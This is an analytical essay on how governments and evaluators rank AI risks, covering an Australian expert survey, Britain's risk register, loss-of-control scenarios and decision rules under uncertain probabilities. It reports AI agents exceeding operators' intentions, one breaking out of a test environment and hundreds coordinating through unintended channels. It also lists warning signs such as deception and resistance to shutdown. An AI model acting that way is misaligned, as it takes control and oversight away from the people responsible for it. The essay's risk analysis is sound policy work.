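The British register method has been tried in full on AI at least once. In 2025 Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that campaigns on AI policy, asked 64 experts to rate five AI threats by likelihood and impact. It called the exercise a stress test of Australian law.

### The Australian stress test

The experts worked in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. These are their ratings, as Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025) gives them:

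| Threat | Example | Experts who thought harm likely | Experts who expected high impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | An AI agent invents the results of a security test | 71% | 48% |
| Open-weight misuse | Criminals strip the safeguards from a model that anyone can download | 52% | 67% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | An agent doing market research breaks into a confidential database | 47% | 43% |
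| Access to dangerous capabilities | A model teaches a novice advanced hacking | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | A model rewrites itself until people can no longer control it | 18% | 74% |

"Likely" means at least a 55% chance, within five years, of harm that kills at least nine Australians or costs at least A$20 million. "High impact" starts at 41 deaths or A$200 million.

The domains rank very differently in the two columns. Unreliable agents come first for likelihood and fourth for impact, while loss of control comes last for likelihood and second for impact. Fifty-four percent of the experts thought loss of control would be catastrophic, which on this scale means more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in losses.

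The experts' own top priority was access to dangerous capabilities. They put its likelihood at 40–50% and its toll at 201 to 1,000 deaths a year, or A$2 billion to A$20 billion, according to the organisers' article in The Strategist, *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025). They put the likelihood of loss of control at 10–20%. On the British grid, dangerous capabilities would score 5 for likelihood and 4 for impact, and loss of control would score 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, so neither clearly outranks the other.

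Changing the length of the forecast can break that tie. The organisers used five years for every threat, but the British register uses only two for malicious risks. If the yearly chance is constant, 40–50% over five years is about 18–24% over two, which scores 4. Dangerous capabilities would then score the same as loss of control on likelihood and lower on impact. The Australian scores therefore aren't directly comparable with British ones.

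More seriously, the likelihood and the impact describe different events. The 10–20% is the chance that loss of control causes at least nine deaths or A$20 million in losses. The chance that it kills more than 1,000 people could be far lower. British officials made a similar mistake when they paired the chance of any flu pandemic with the toll of an exceptionally bad one.

The organisers still concluded that loss of control is "comparable to pandemics in likelihood and consequence". The British pandemic scenario has 840,000 deaths, but the top impact band starts just above 1,000 and has no upper limit, which is partly why the two risks are in the same square of the grid.

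The panel has limits too. Good Ancestors wants an Australian AI Act and a national AI safety institute, and depending on the threat, 78% to 93% of its experts rated the government's existing measures inadequate. The experts came from universities, law firms and AI labs, according to Australians for AI Safety's press release *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). Alexander Saeri, the first author of the MIT survey, also contributed to the Australian report, so the two exercises aren't fully independent.

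The panel was so small that the gap between the 54% who rated loss of control catastrophic and the 42% who rated dangerous capabilities catastrophic is about eight people. The threats also overlap, since downloading a model and removing its safeguards is one way to get dangerous capabilities. The test is decent evidence that informed people take all five threats seriously, but weak evidence about which ranks first.

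### Where the British government puts AI

The British government does not place AI as such on the register's grid. It first classed AI as a chronic risk in 2023, which set it apart from immediate dangers such as terrorist attacks (Digital Watch, *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk*). The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) now assesses chronic risks separately and covers 26 medium- and long-term problems.

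The register also covers AI indirectly, as a factor that worsens other risks. The 2026 edition added seven risks, including cyberattacks on data centres, water companies and police systems. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) links these attacks to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that each of these attacks has a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact, which means up to 200 deaths.

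In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), replying for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not say yes or no, but said that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the science and technology department had its own AI risk register, which included loss of control. When the new edition came out in July, the Cabinet Office named five of the seven additions, and loss of control was not among those five.

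### What the chronic label changes

Calling a risk chronic is useful because some harms from AI may not fit a register scenario, which describes an emergency that starts at some point and does its damage within a limited period. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes concerns that range from an AI system quickly copying itself out of its developer's computers to people gradually losing power. A death toll for the next five years would capture little of the harm from a gradual loss of power.

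The disadvantage is that a chronic risk isn't plotted on the grid, so officials can't compare it directly with a flood or a pandemic. It also has no reasonable worst-case scenario for emergency planners to prepare for. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, criticised the 2023 register for leaving AI out of the acute risks, since AI could worsen accidents, cyberattacks and false information.

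Planning for loss of control seemed thin in early 2026. When asked in *Artificial Intelligence* how the government coordinated its preparations, Narayan (2026) described research, including up to £27 million for work on making AI systems follow people's goals, but named no response plan.

That summer, AI agents caused several incidents that were hard to describe as chronic. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that agents had gone beyond what their operators intended while working alone for hours or days. One used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels nobody had meant them to have.

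All the incidents began in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately reduced, and Narayan judged that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. This makes them weak evidence about how often a well-protected system would escape, but they did show that control can be lost suddenly. The government is now preparing for this, and has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that a major incident of this kind could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle.

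A domain can have both a chronic entry and an acute one. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers climate change and changes in terrorism, while the register has scenarios for floods and terrorist attacks. AI could be treated the same way, with gradual effects in the first document and a sudden loss of control in the second. The register could include a loss of control even if its size is uncertain, since the 2026 edition already gives a large digital outage a range of scores, from 1% to over 25% for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact.

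### Twelve versions of losing control

An entry for loss of control would need a worst case, and published ones vary widely. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), a team at Apollo Research, searched 130 works for scenarios. A passage counted as a scenario if it described the events leading to an outcome or argued in detail how an AI system could cause it. Forty scenarios also met at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of them described the outcome concretely enough for the researchers to estimate its economic cost.

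Four of the 12 loss-of-control scenarios end in human extinction. The others are two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure, a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. Their estimated costs range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, an 18,000-fold difference within a single domain. That is larger than the gap between two domains in the three-domain example, where the pandemic kills 10,000 times as many people as the cyberattack. An evaluator's choice of loss-of-control scenario could therefore matter more than the difference between those two domains.

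The true range may be wider still. Dividing $550 trillion by 8 billion people gives about $69,000 per life, even less than the $100,000 per death that the MIT survey's scale implies.

Stix and colleagues plot the scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). But they use the same cost estimate for both, because the scenarios include little information about persistence. The chart therefore doesn't show the difference between a severe but brief disaster and a milder one that nobody can stop, which would matter to anyone planning a response.

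Stix and colleagues take their lower boundary for loss of control from the US government's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment. It treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if the attack cost at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. This was the assessment's highest economic threshold; floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure qualified at $100 million. They call anything below $1.4 billion a "deviation". Above it, they distinguish "bounded" loss of control, which people can eventually contain, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and affects all of humanity. Eight of the scenarios are bounded and four are strict.

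Stix and colleagues found no scenarios below the threshold and infer that the term "loss of control" doesn't cover smaller events. A simpler explanation is that people rarely write detailed scenarios about minor accidents. The large share of extinction scenarios may also be misleading. The researchers point out that extinction is unusually easy to put a cost on, which made these scenarios more likely to pass the final test. They also left out gradual disempowerment and didn't estimate how likely any scenario was, so an evaluator can use their collection to find candidates for the worst case but not to tell which ones are plausible.

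### Writing scenarios for one domain

Using the same procedure in every domain makes it harder for evaluators to pick a worst case that produces the ranking they prefer. The procedure below uses domain B, the cyberattack on hospitals and power, as its example, with invented numbers.

1. Write three scenarios of rising severity, such as B's local outage, national outage and grid collapse.
2. List the steps each scenario needs and what AI contributes to them. A national outage might need a flaw in software that most hospitals share, an attack that spreads before anyone fixes the flaw, and backups that also fail. Continue until the outcome is concrete enough to estimate a toll.
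3. State which safeguards are working, both in the AI model and in the outside world. A scenario based on the incidents of summer 2026, for example, should say whether the agent has the reduced safeguards of a test or the full set.
4. Give each scenario a probability range that covers any event of roughly that size.
5. Ask outsiders to challenge the result. They should make their own estimates before they see the evaluator's, and some of them should have nothing to gain from a high or low ranking.

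For domain B, the fourth step might produce these ranges:

| Scenario | Deaths | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outage | 50 | 10–30% | 5–15 |
| National outage | 1,000 | 1–10% | 10–100 |
| Long collapse of the power grid | 50,000 | 0.01–1% | 5–500 |

Domain B's total is between 20 and 615 expected deaths a year. The earlier single estimate for B was 100, but the top of this range is higher than the 500 deaths from bad health advice in domain A. Most of the uncertainty comes from the grid collapse, so the outsiders should concentrate on that scenario.

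Several signs show that a scenario is badly written. If the story works just as well without AI, its toll doesn't belong in an AI ranking. If the evaluator makes the outcome ten times worse but keeps the same probability, that probability probably belongs to a milder event, as it did in the Australian test. If outsiders read the same text and their estimates of the death toll differ a hundredfold, the scenario has left out something important, such as how long the power stays off.

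If the same safeguard would stop all three scenarios, they differ only in scale, and an evaluator who uses them would test for only one kind of attack.

Too much detail can also mislead, because a vivid story seems more convincing even though each added step makes it less likely. If a scenario has four steps, each with a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole scenario has about a 6% chance. If the evaluator has given it 30%, either the 50% estimates are too low or the 30% is too high.

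## Deciding when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Experts can agree on what a scenario describes and still disagree widely about how likely it is. Suppose outside experts' estimates of the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic, domain C in the three-domain example, range from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and nobody can show that either end is wrong. Domain C's expected deaths are then between 20 and 2,000 a year, which could be well below or well above the 500 from bad health advice in domain A.

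Decision theorists use the term "ambiguity" for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. An evaluator can respond by planning for what could happen without using probabilities, or by adopting a rule that uses the full range of plausible probabilities.

### Planning for what could happen

The American sociologist Lee Clarke is the main advocate of possibilistic reasoning, or planning for what could happen. In *Worst Cases*, Clarke (2005) complained that modern societies equate thinking in probabilities with reason. Clarke's article *Possibilistic thinking* adds that large disasters don't follow anything like a bell curve, which makes ordinary probability a poor guide to them. That is true, but the heavy-tailed distributions that researchers fit to wars and epidemics don't assume a bell curve.

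In University of Chicago Press' *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, Clarke says that air passengers know a crash is very unlikely, but also know what happens when a plane gets into serious trouble at 30,000 feet. Clarke thinks it is reasonable to worry about both the likelihood and the consequences, and notes that people buy life insurance even though they will probably not die today. Thinking about consequences can also reveal needs that a likelihood score would hide. In a severe flu epidemic, for instance, undertakers become as important as the engineers who run the power grid.

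The insurance example is weaker than it looks because it only supports paying a little to avoid a small chance of a large loss, which anyone who multiplies the size of a loss by its probability already accepts. Insurers set their prices using death rates. People buy because the price is small compared with the loss, and nobody would pay half their income to insure against dying today.

The British sociologist Frank Furedi argues in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* that possibilistic reasoning is harmful. The answer to "what can possibly go wrong" is always "everything", he says, and people then start to treat what could happen as what probably will. He also argues that calling a threat unknowable makes people feel powerless, because they have to understand a problem before they can solve it. One of his examples is the millennium bug, a fault that experts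 expected in computers when the year changed to 2000. Popular books predicted that banks, power supplies and air traffic would all fail. They didn't, but programmers had spent years repairing systems, so it is hard to tell how exaggerated the warnings were.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, makes four objections to worst-case thinking in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010). He says worst-case thinkers consider the harm an action might do and ignore its possible benefits. They expect its supporters to prove that disaster is impossible, which nobody can do. They fill gaps in their knowledge with imagination. They can also defend any position or its opposite. For example, a new nuclear plant could melt down, but without it a country could run out of power and collapse into anarchy. In *Nightmare Scenario*, Evans (2012) gives the "one percent doctrine", which treats a 1% threat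 as a certainty, as one of the clearest examples of such thinking.

Schneier criticizes people who act as if the worst outcome were certain, which Clarke doesn't recommend. *Possibilistic thinking* stresses consequences "while not ignoring their likelihood". But an evaluator who considers likelihood has to decide how much weight to give it, and that requires some view of the probabilities. Schneier's last objection is the most serious one for a ranking. Disasters are possible in every domain, so possibility alone isn't enough to rank them. For example, a flaw in a popular chatbot could mislead millions of patients, and a cyberattack could shut down a power grid for months.

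### Two tests for arguments from possibility

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, a paper about nanotechnology, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) looks for a way to separate good arguments of this kind from bad ones. He calls them mere possibility arguments, meaning arguments that nobody should take an action because it could lead to a terrible outcome. Some are sound. If a visitor to an arms factory puts a new pistol to his head for fun, "it could be loaded" is a good enough reason to stop him, even without evidence that it is. But people can invent an unlimited number of these arguments, because almost any action could set off a chain of events that ends in war.

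Hansson therefore proposes two tests. The test of alternative effects is whether the same action could lead to an opposite outcome that is no less plausible and at least as important. For example, possible toxicity after many years is a weak argument against tiny devices that carry drugs to an organ, because the devices could also cure diseases better than current treatments do. The test of alternative causes is whether the bad outcome is just as plausible without the action. Nanotechnology could widen the gap between rich and poor, for example, but so could any useful technology.

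A ban on AI that is good at biology is hard to defend under Hansson's test of alternative effects, because such AI might help stop a pandemic as well as start one. Testing the AI is easier to defend. Its main drawback is that it takes time that could go to another domain, where something else could go wrong. A cyberattack on hospitals (domain B) is no less plausible than a pandemic (domain C), but it would kill 2,000 people instead of 20 million, so it doesn't defeat the argument for testing in domain C. Loss of control might, because its worst case could be at least as bad as a pandemic and nobody can say which is more plausible. Hansson's tests can rule out weak arguments, but they can't rank the most severe domains.

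*Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* applies similar reasoning to medical ethics and warns that unrealistic scenarios can distract from problems in the care of actual patients. An evaluator with only a week faces the same trade-off between studying unrealistic scenarios and studying actual problems.

### Whether a 5% chance is enough

*AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that "even a five percent probability" of the worst loss of control should compel decision-makers to treat it as a security priority (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). The paper offers 5% as a level that would justify action, not as an estimate of the risk.

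This conclusion can rest on expected harm, even though it sounds like possibilistic reasoning. If the worst case is extinction, a 5% chance means 400 million expected deaths among people alive today. Spread over a century, that is 4 million a year, far more than any domain in the three-domain example. If 5% were 500 times too high, the true chance of 0.01% would still mean 8,000 expected deaths a year, and an evaluator who ranked by expected harm would still agree with the conclusion. It is harder to establish whether the true chance is even as high as 0.01%, and over what period, since 5% within five years is a very different claim from 5% within a century.

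Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose watching for seven warning signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and attempts to acquire resources without permission. They would rate the evidence on a scale from 0, where nobody has seen any of these signs, to 5, where people can no longer correct the systems. They argue that this monitoring would be useful however likely loss of control is. That is a better argument than the 5% claim, because monitoring takes little effort compared with the harm it might help prevent and can begin before anyone settles the probability.

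### Rules for a range of probabilities

Decision theorists have developed several rules for choosing under ambiguity. To apply them, suppose the evaluator can test only one domain and that testing a domain would prevent all its harm.

Someone who follows maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worst possible year, the cyberattack and the pandemic both happen. Testing A would leave 20,002,000 deaths in that year, testing B 20,000,500, and testing C 2,500. A person following maximin would therefore test C, even if the chance of a pandemic were 1 in a trillion.

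The result changes if testing is imperfect. Suppose testing would halve A's deaths, or halve the chance of B or C. The worst year then includes a pandemic whatever the evaluator does. Only testing A would reduce that year's toll, by 250 deaths, so maximin selects A. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), an article published by the legal research group LawAI, makes the related point that maximin can't help anyone choose between pandemic policies, because no policy can rule out a disastrous pandemic.

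Minimax regret is more useful. An option's regret is how many more deaths the best choice would have prevented. The evaluator finds the largest possible regret for each option and picks the option where it is smallest.

| Domain tested | Regret if C's chance is 1 in a million | Regret if C's chance is 1 in 10,000 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| B | 400 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
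| C | 480 | 0 | 480 |

The rule favors C, because testing C by mistake would lead to at most 480 more expected deaths than the best choice, while testing A by mistake could lead to 1,500 more. The rule can also be used to divide testing time between domains. If each hour of testing in a domain prevents the same share of its deaths, spending 76% of the time on C and 24% on A reduces the largest regret to about 364 expected deaths.

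The drawback is that the order depends on which other domains are on the list. Suppose the evaluator adds a domain H, with expected deaths anywhere between 0 and 3,000 a year. Testing C could now prevent 20 deaths when testing H would have prevented 3,000, a regret of 2,980. The largest regrets for H, A and B are 2,000, 2,500 and 2,900, so C drops from first to last, although nothing about A, B or C has changed.

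Another option is to calculate expected harm using the worst credible probability, the highest one that anyone can reasonably defend. C then has 2,000 expected deaths and ranks first. Unlike maximin, this rule responds to evidence. If new research ruled out any chance above 1 in 40,000, C would fall below A. But the rule also favours domains that nobody understands, because their ranges are wider. This is partly reasonable, since testing a poorly understood domain can teach evaluators more. However, a single extreme estimate can put a domain at the top if nobody can refute it.

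A weighted mix of the best and worst cases, which economists call the Hurwicz criterion, avoids relying only on the extreme. If w is the weight on the pessimistic end, C's score is

2,000w + 20(1 − w)

This is more than A's 500 when w is above 480/1,980, or about 24%, so an evaluator can be fairly optimistic and still put C first. No evidence can determine the right weight, but the break-even point shows how pessimistic an evaluator must be to rank C above A. That point depends heavily on the top of the range. If the highest credible chance were 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the pessimistic end would need 49% of the weight.

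Banks use a different rule, often called expected shortfall, which averages the worst share q of outcomes. The result equals expected harm when q is 100% and approaches the size of the worst outcome as q approaches zero. The following averages use the example's original chance for C, 1 in 100,000.

| Years counted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years | 500 | 100 | 200 |
| Worst 40% | 500 | 250 | 500 |
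| Worst 10% | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Worst 1% | 500 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

C leads whenever q is below 40%. All its deaths fall in a tiny fraction of years, so counting fewer years raises its average, while A's stays at 500. This measure is a sensible way to give disasters extra weight, but it doesn't solve the problem of ambiguity because it still needs a probability for C. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, C leads for every value of q, but if it is 1 in a million, C leads only when q is below 1%.

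### Averaging the experts

An evaluator might replace the range with a single number, but the ranking then depends on which average they use. The arithmetic mean of 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 is about 1 in 20,000, so C has 1,010 expected deaths and ranks first. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two probabilities, is 1 in 100,000, so C has 200 expected deaths and A ranks first.

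People who forecast AI risk have had the same argument. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* estimated a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI and warned that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. In the comments on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates defended a form of geometric averaging as the default but accepted that there was also a reasonable argument for simple means.

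For expected harm, the arithmetic mean is the better choice if each expert is equally likely to be right. A 50% chance of 2,000 deaths a year and a 50% chance of 20 gives an expected 1,010 deaths a year. The geometric mean describes a typical opinion and gives little weight to the possibility that the most worried expert is correct.

However, one expert's estimate can dominate an arithmetic mean. If nine experts say 1 in a million and a tenth says 1 in 1,000, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 10,000 and C has roughly 2,000 expected deaths. With the geometric mean, it has about 40. Before ranking C first, the evaluator should find out whether the tenth expert knows something the others don't or has misunderstood something.

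### The precautionary principle

Governments often deal with ambiguity through the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for action against a serious threat before anyone has established its probability. These rules differ greatly in what they require.

The weak version, which Furedi quotes from two American scholars, holds that uncertainty "is no excuse for inaction against serious or irreversible risks". An evaluator who accepts this can't remove C from the list just because its probability is unknown. The weak version is hard to dispute, but it doesn't help the evaluator decide whether to rank C above A.

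The strong version requires precautions against any possible serious harm, and often requires anyone who wants to go ahead with an activity to prove that it is safe. Phillips-Robins describes a new drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term danger that the trials missed. A regulator who applied the strong version would have to reject it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this version forbids every option, including doing nothing. Phillips-Robins illustrates the objection with research on new pathogens, which might cause the next pandemic or provide the means to stop it. If any possible catastrophe is enough to forbid an action, a government can neither allow the research nor ban it. AI might likewise destroy humanity or cure its worst diseases.

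A narrower, catastrophic version applies only when the worst outcome would be a catastrophe and its probability is unknown. In the three-domain example, it would cover only C, so C would come first. Read argues in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* that precaution escapes the usual criticisms when it is limited to threats that could be indefinitely bad. This is a good reply to Sunstein when only one option carries such a threat. For example, the harm from a week of testing is limited, while the harm from a pandemic might not be. The reply is weaker when either option could lead to catastrophe, as when a ban blocks AI that might have helped to stop a pandemic.

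Other defenders would apply the principle only above a minimum level of plausibility. Phillips-Robins replies that setting this level requires probabilities, and that anyone who has them might as well do an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But a threshold can take less knowledge to apply than a cost-benefit analysis. It is much easier to say that C's chance is at least 1 in a million than to say whether it is above 1 in 40,000, which is what determines whether C beats A on expected harm. Phillips-Robins is right, though, that a threshold still requires numbers. If the evaluator set it at 1 in 100,000, in the middle of the experts' range, the experts would still disagree about whether C passed.

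The principle can also set how much evidence is needed, instead of which actions are allowed. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that claims about an AI system's safety need stronger evidence when a failure would be more severe and harder to reverse. Navaie draws on aviation's numerical limit on catastrophic failures but doesn't propose a similar number for AI, because there are no reliable records to calculate it from. This version of the principle doesn't forbid every option. An evaluator would need more evidence to declare a model safe in C than in A. But Navaie accepts that no amount of testing can cover everything a general-purpose model might do, so the evaluator still has to decide when to stop testing.

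### Whether to use the numbers at all

Some critics think estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are so poor that governments should ignore them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that forecasters can justify an estimate in only three ways. They can use records of similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. They can use a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. Otherwise they have to rely on their own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork.

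The guesses also differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median for superforecasters was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

The superforecasters' good records don't settle who is right, because such records are almost no evidence of skill with very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives an answer below 1%. Showing that the other is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another. Underestimating is also much riskier for a forecaster's score than overestimating, since under the first method anyone who gives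 zero to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Unsure forecasters therefore have a reason to choose the high end of their range. In the three-domain example, a good record on other questions is little reason to believe the expert who says 1 in 10,000 over the one who says 1 in a million.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, points out that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one. Numbers also make it easier to see how people respond to new evidence. While news reports contradicted one another, Metaculus users raised their estimate of the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that forecasting works for wars a few weeks ahead, but weak evidence that it works for extinction,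 which has no precedent and would leave nobody to check the forecast.

A reader's comment under the original essay is more damaging. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know this. They also argue that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter asks why those policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high.

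Their case depends partly on the principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. Choosing what to test first limits nobody's freedom, so an evaluator can act on weaker evidence than a government needs to ban a technology. Domain C is also easier to assess than extinction, since researchers can at least measure how much AI helps people with laboratory work.

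Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, would replace probabilities with the economist G. L. S. Shackle's ratings of how surprising each outcome would be. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so an analyst has to reserve some for outcomes that nobody has thought of, and nobody knows how much. Surprise ratings have no fixed total, so the analyst can add a new kind of cyberattack to domain B without changing the other ratings.

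Derbyshire's main example is the British response to Covid-19. The government spent time modelling the epidemic before imposing a strict quarantine, and its models underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. By one estimate, acting a week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. But the example is a better argument for taking the uncertainty in an estimate seriously than for abandoning probability. If ministers had considered how much worse it would be to underestimate the spread than to overestimate it, expected harm could also have led them to act sooner. Ratings of surprise would also leave an evaluator with the problem of comparing a very surprising pandemic with an unsurprising 500 deaths.

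Phillips-Robins disagrees that some probabilities are impossible to give. People who say they can't estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow still take the train, which implies they think the chance is small. Policymakers can't avoid choosing either, because doing nothing is also a choice. Similarly, an evaluator who tests C before A to prevent the most expected deaths is acting as if C's chance were above 1 in 40,000.

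This is a strong argument against refusing to think about probability, but it doesn't make the implied number accurate. Phillips-Robins recognises the limits of such numbers and proposes changing the American government's guidance on regulation. Agencies would estimate costs and benefits even for catastrophes, and when the result depends on a tiny chance of an enormous harm, they would also have to make a plausible case in words. For C, an evaluator would have to explain who might attempt an attack, which steps AI would make easier and why existing safeguards might fail.

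### Rules that a testing budget can follow

An evaluator can't use the mere possibility of harm or the strong precautionary principle to divide a limited budget, because both would require action in every domain. Maximin fails too, because no test can rule out the worst outcome. With the catastrophic version of the precautionary principle, the evaluator can rank C above A and B, but can't rank pandemics against loss of control if both could be catastrophic.

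The other rules can all produce a ranking if the evaluator applies them consistently. The weighted mix is probably the most practical. The evaluator should choose the weight before seeing the results, then apply the same weight and the same standard for a credible probability to every domain. With a weight of 50% on the pessimistic end, C gets 1,010 and ranks first. The evaluator can then report that C would lose first place if the weight fell below 24%, so that anyone who disagrees with the ranking can see what weight they would have to accept to change it.

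It also helps to ask experts the easier question of whether C's probability is above 1 in 40,000, because the choice between A and C on expected harm depends only on that. If most experts are confident that it is, they don't need to agree on the exact figure.

If they remain divided, the evaluator can split the week, which is the minimax regret choice, or begin with tests that would be useful at either end of the range. For example, checking whether users can get around a model's safeguards could help prevent cyberattacks as well as pandemics, so it would be worth doing even if C's chance turned out to be 1 in a million.

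## Deciding how much extinction counts beyond its death toll

An evaluator who has settled on a probability for a pandemic still has to decide how bad the worst pandemic would be. So far, expected harm has been measured by the number of deaths, which makes killing all 8 billion people alive 400 times as bad as killing 20 million. Many philosophers think this measure leaves out most of the loss, because extinction also prevents the lives of everyone who would have come later.

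Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of domain C's pandemics ended in extinction. C would then have a 1 in 100 million chance each year of killing 8 billion people, which adds 80 expected deaths to the existing 200. The total of 280 is still below the 500 deaths from bad health advice in domain A. But if the evaluator multiplies the extinction deaths by some number m to reflect the extra loss, C's score is

200 + 80m

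and C passes A when m is above 3.75. The multiplier needed depends heavily on how often a pandemic would end in extinction, which nobody knows.

| Share of C's pandemics that end in extinction | Expected extinction deaths per year | Multiplier at which C passes A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 800 | None needed |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 3.75 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 37.5 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.08 | 3,750 |

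The 1 in 10,000 in the third row is Millett and Snyder-Beattie's guess.

Ranking by worst-case severity needs no multiplier here, since C already comes first. With a cut-off of 1 in 100,000 a year, like the British register's, extinction wouldn't count as plausible, and C's worst case would stay at 20 million deaths.

### The argument from lost generations

The British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. Survivors could rebuild, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, whereas civilisation is only a few thousand years old.

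The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent. According to *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023), he imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years. With lifespans of 100 years, that makes 10^16 future lives, or 1.25 million for each person alive today. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. Rendall, who writes on population ethics, cites a similar estimate that killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than killing 99%.

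Calculations like these support longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) says that recent defences of longtermism all appeal to the astronomical scale of the far future, which most plausibly comes from the number of people who might live in it. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He also argues that extinction would be especially bad because it would waste what earlier generations built and passed on. Parfit mentioned people who care less about total happiness than about future achievements in science, art and justice. These last two reasons don't depend on how many people might live in the future, so they can justify a multiplier above 1 without implying one in the millions.

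With a multiplier of 1.25 million, C scores 100 million a year and A's 500 deaths become irrelevant. C would stay ahead unless fewer than 1 in 330 million of its pandemics ended in extinction. The ranking of domains then depends almost entirely on their chances of extinction. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, but wars that stopped short of existential catastrophe would hardly count. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the leading arguments for extinction by AI could shift priority towards AI's immediate harms.

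### How people judge Parfit's comparison

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether Parfit was right about most people. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the gap was larger between the first and second or between the second and third. The study classed those who chose the gap between 80% and 100% as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

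| Group | No prompt | Reminded of long-term consequences | Told survivors would reach a much better future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British adults | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American adults | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | Not asked | 77% |
| People committed to reducing existential risk | 86% | Not asked | 95% |

Parfit had correctly predicted the public's unprompted answer. Schubert and colleagues suspected that people were thinking about the victims, so they also asked about catastrophes that killed zebras or made people sterile. The share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad rose to 44% when the catastrophe killed zebras and 47% when it sterilised people. Among Americans it rose to 35% and 29%, though the increase for sterilisation could have been due to chance.

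Schubert and colleagues conclude that people neglect the long term unless someone mentions it. They add that more reflective participants were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Their interpretation is reasonable, but participants given the reminder also read that survivors could have a long future, which may have hinted at the expected answer. The description of a better future went further and included an end to war, crime and depression. In a separate study, Americans expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

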